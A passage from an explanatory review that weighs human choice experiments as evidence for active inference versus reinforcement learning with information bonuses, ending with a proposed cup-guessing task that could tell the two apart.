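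The advantage depended on letting each student have a different precision, which sets how consistently a person follows the scores. When the researchers gave everyone the same precision, the two models had almost equal totals. In the entropy model, precision also affects how strongly a person favours variety, so a single value may have fit some students poorly.

On trials where the entropy model clearly favoured one lottery and the utility model did not, students chose the favoured lottery 75 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of new choices, because the researchers had fitted both models to data that included these choices.

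A second experiment replaced the snacks with coloured squares that had no monetary value. The 19 participants again tended to choose the option with more colours. The researchers describe this behaviour as keeping options open, but that description fits no better here than it did for the gamble, because chance determined which snack or colour people got. Options with higher entropy also put more items on the screen, so people may simply have liked variety or a fuller display.

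Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility theorist could add a bonus for entropy, but argue that active inference requires one. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* describes surprise minimisation as an extension of utility maximisation, not its opposite. That description fits the results better than the 2015 paper's title does, because expected utility influenced every student's choices.

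### Tasks in which people learn

The two-step task is a standard test of whether people plan with a model. A first choice leads to one of two places with probability 0.7 and to the other with 0.3. The person then chooses between two options whose chances of reward drift over time. Gijsen and colleagues reanalysed four datasets from this task, comparing active inference with the usual reinforcement learning model, which mixes model-free and model-based estimates and has no information bonus.

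| Data | Participants | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | Active inference |
| Spaceship | 21 | Active inference |
| Online | 197 | Reinforcement learning slightly by AIC, active inference by BIC |
| Shock | 36 | Reinforcement learning slightly by AIC, active inference by BIC |

About half of all participants gave information enough weight to affect their choices. But the two models also differed in how they learned and planned. The active inference model kept a distribution over each reward probability and gradually forgot old evidence, while the model-based reinforcement learning model kept only a single estimate of each probability. In the published equations, active inference scores a first choice by adding the scores of both options that might follow, while model-based reinforcement learning counts only the better one.

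In the two smaller datasets, the advantage of active inference correlated strongly with signs of model-based planning (0.71 and 0.63) and less strongly with sensitivity to information. Gijsen and colleagues conclude that learning with probability distributions probably contributed to the better fit. They also found that simulated agents with the fitted parameters reproduced only part of people's exploration.

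Ryan Smith and colleagues have used active inference models mainly to measure differences between groups of people. *Imprecise action selection in substance use disorder* (2020) studied how 147 people with substance use disorders and 54 healthy volunteers balanced exploring and exploiting. *Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder* (Smith, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) followed up the question over a year. These measurements can be useful even if other models also explain the choices well.

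*Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders* (Hakimi, Chou and colleagues, 2024) directly compared seven reinforcement learning models with eight active inference models. Participants included 242 people with depression, many of whom also had anxiety. They chose repeatedly among three options with unknown chances of reward, in 20 blocks of 16 choices. An active inference model performed best, with an exceedance probability of 1, and correctly predicted 67 per cent of choices, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing.

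The best-fitting model had separate learning rates for wins and losses, a forgetting rate, and a "pessimism" parameter that reduced the incentive to try unfamiliar options. It was compared with variants of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which adjusts an estimate by a fraction of each prediction error. The better fit could therefore have come from the learning rule as well as from the credit the model gives for gaining information, as in the two-step task.

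### Asking the ranger

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 25 participants during a choice task. On each of 120 trials, participants chose between a safe path that always gave six apples and a risky path that gave between zero and twelve. The risky path was randomly good or poor on each trial. On some trials, participants could give a ranger one apple to find out which it was.

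Participants usually asked, but a reward maximiser who knew the odds would ask too. The risky path gives an average of 9.6 apples when it is good and 2.4 when it is poor, so both paths average six apples if the person doesn't ask. Asking and then choosing the better path gives an average of 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 6.8 apples.

Active inference had a better BIC than either a model-free or a model-based reinforcement learning model. The model-based model is a useful comparison because Zhang and colleagues had it learn the payoffs the same way as the active inference model and account for how asking would improve the next choice. But it had no bonus for learning the payoffs.

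When told that the risky path was poor, participants often tried it in early trials before turning to the safe one. Curiosity about the payoffs can explain this, but so can reward maximisation, if participants expected to use the knowledge later. When participants did not know which kind of path they faced, they chose the safe and risky paths about equally often. This does not fit easily with the preference for varied outcomes in the snack lottery, unless risk aversion cancelled it out.

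In the recordings, activity in frontal regions, including the frontal pole and middle frontal gyrus, correlated more strongly with expected free energy than with expected reward alone. A reward-based score with an information bonus could produce the same signal, so the correlations don't identify the objective the brain uses. A reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues also advised caution about the locations, which changed with the analysis method.

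Reinforcement learning, like active inference, can use beliefs about hidden states, so signs of Bayesian inference in the brain do not favour active inference. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) discusses evidence that dopamine neurons signal updates to reward estimates based on such beliefs.

### Random and directed exploration

Robert Wilson and colleagues reported in 2014 that people explore both by choosing more randomly and by deliberately favouring options they know less about. Participants first had to sample one option more often than another, then made either one or six free choices. They chose the less familiar option more often when they had six choices left, so at least part of their interest in information depended on being able to use it.

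In 2018, Samuel Gershman found that people mix random and directed exploration. Reinforcement learning models can represent both by combining noisy choice with a bonus for uncertainty. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (2024) compared such models on human choices between two options. The model with both kinds of exploration had the best average BIC under each of the two learning rules tested.

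The two-step and ranger studies did not compare active inference with a reward-maximising model that includes an information bonus. Outperforming a model without the bonus shows that the bonus helps to predict choices, but not that people minimise expected free energy.

### Why choices may fit both frameworks equally well

Because rewards and log-preferences can be converted into each other, models that use only expected reward or only pragmatic value can predict identical choices. Data can separate the frameworks only through the remaining terms in expected free energy: entropy, ambiguity and information gain. But a reinforcement learning model can include these terms too. Suppose the two models score actions as follows before applying a softmax:

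active inference: γ × (β × expected reward + information gain)

reinforcement learning with a bonus: β′ × (expected reward + b × information gain)

Here γ and β′ control how consistently the person follows each score, and b is the reward value of one nat of information. If someone's choices imply a weight of 0.5 on reward and 0.8 on information, the first model fits with γ = 0.8 and β = 0.625, and the second with β′ = 0.5 and b = 1.6. The two models give every choice the same probability, so no amount of data from this task could distinguish them.

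Different exploration bonuses predict different choices. As an option becomes familiar, expected information gain shrinks faster than a bonus of 1/√n after n visits, so researchers could test which one better matches how quickly people's curiosity fades. But if information gain matched better, a reinforcement learning researcher could adopt it as a bonus, and the result would not favour active inference.

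Zhang and colleagues present the flexibility of Bayesian models as a strength. They cite the complete class theorem, which they interpret to mean that, for any behaviour, some set of prior beliefs makes it look like ideal Bayesian choice. Strictly, the theorem applies only to decision rules that no alternative can improve on in every case. But if researchers can choose a model's priors and preferences after seeing the data, the model has little chance of failing. Zhang and colleagues also fitted separate weights for reward and for two kinds of information, which removed the fixed relative weighting that expected free energy implies.

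### A task that could separate them

A better test would offer information that cannot affect any later reward. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be under any of m cups, and a participant can pay to see where it is. The round then ends, and the ball's position affects neither the participant's fee nor later rounds. Someone who maximises only money should never pay, while an agent that minimises expected free energy should pay up to ln(m)/β.

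The experimenter would have to keep the answer hidden from participants who do not pay, because an agent that plans ahead would not pay for information it would get anyway. Every round should also show the same number of cups, with some marked as empty, so that differences in the number of cups on display cannot explain the choices.

Gijsen and colleagues point out that ordinary bandit tasks link information to reward, because people see outcomes only for the options they choose. They cite an experiment in which Horvath and colleagues weakened this link by hiding the reward on some trials, and found that people were sensitive to information gain. In a repeated task, however, people may want the information for later choices, a possibility the cups would rule out.

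If people paid to look, that would be evidence against the idea that they maximise only money, but a reinforcement learning model could still include a reward for knowing. The test would be stricter if researchers estimated β in one condition and used it to predict choices in another. Someone who pays at most 2 pence to look when there are two possible cups has a β of 0.35 per penny. Expected free energy then predicts a limit of 4 pence for four cups and 6 pence for eight. If the person would pay no more for eight cups than for two, the formula would be wrong about that person.
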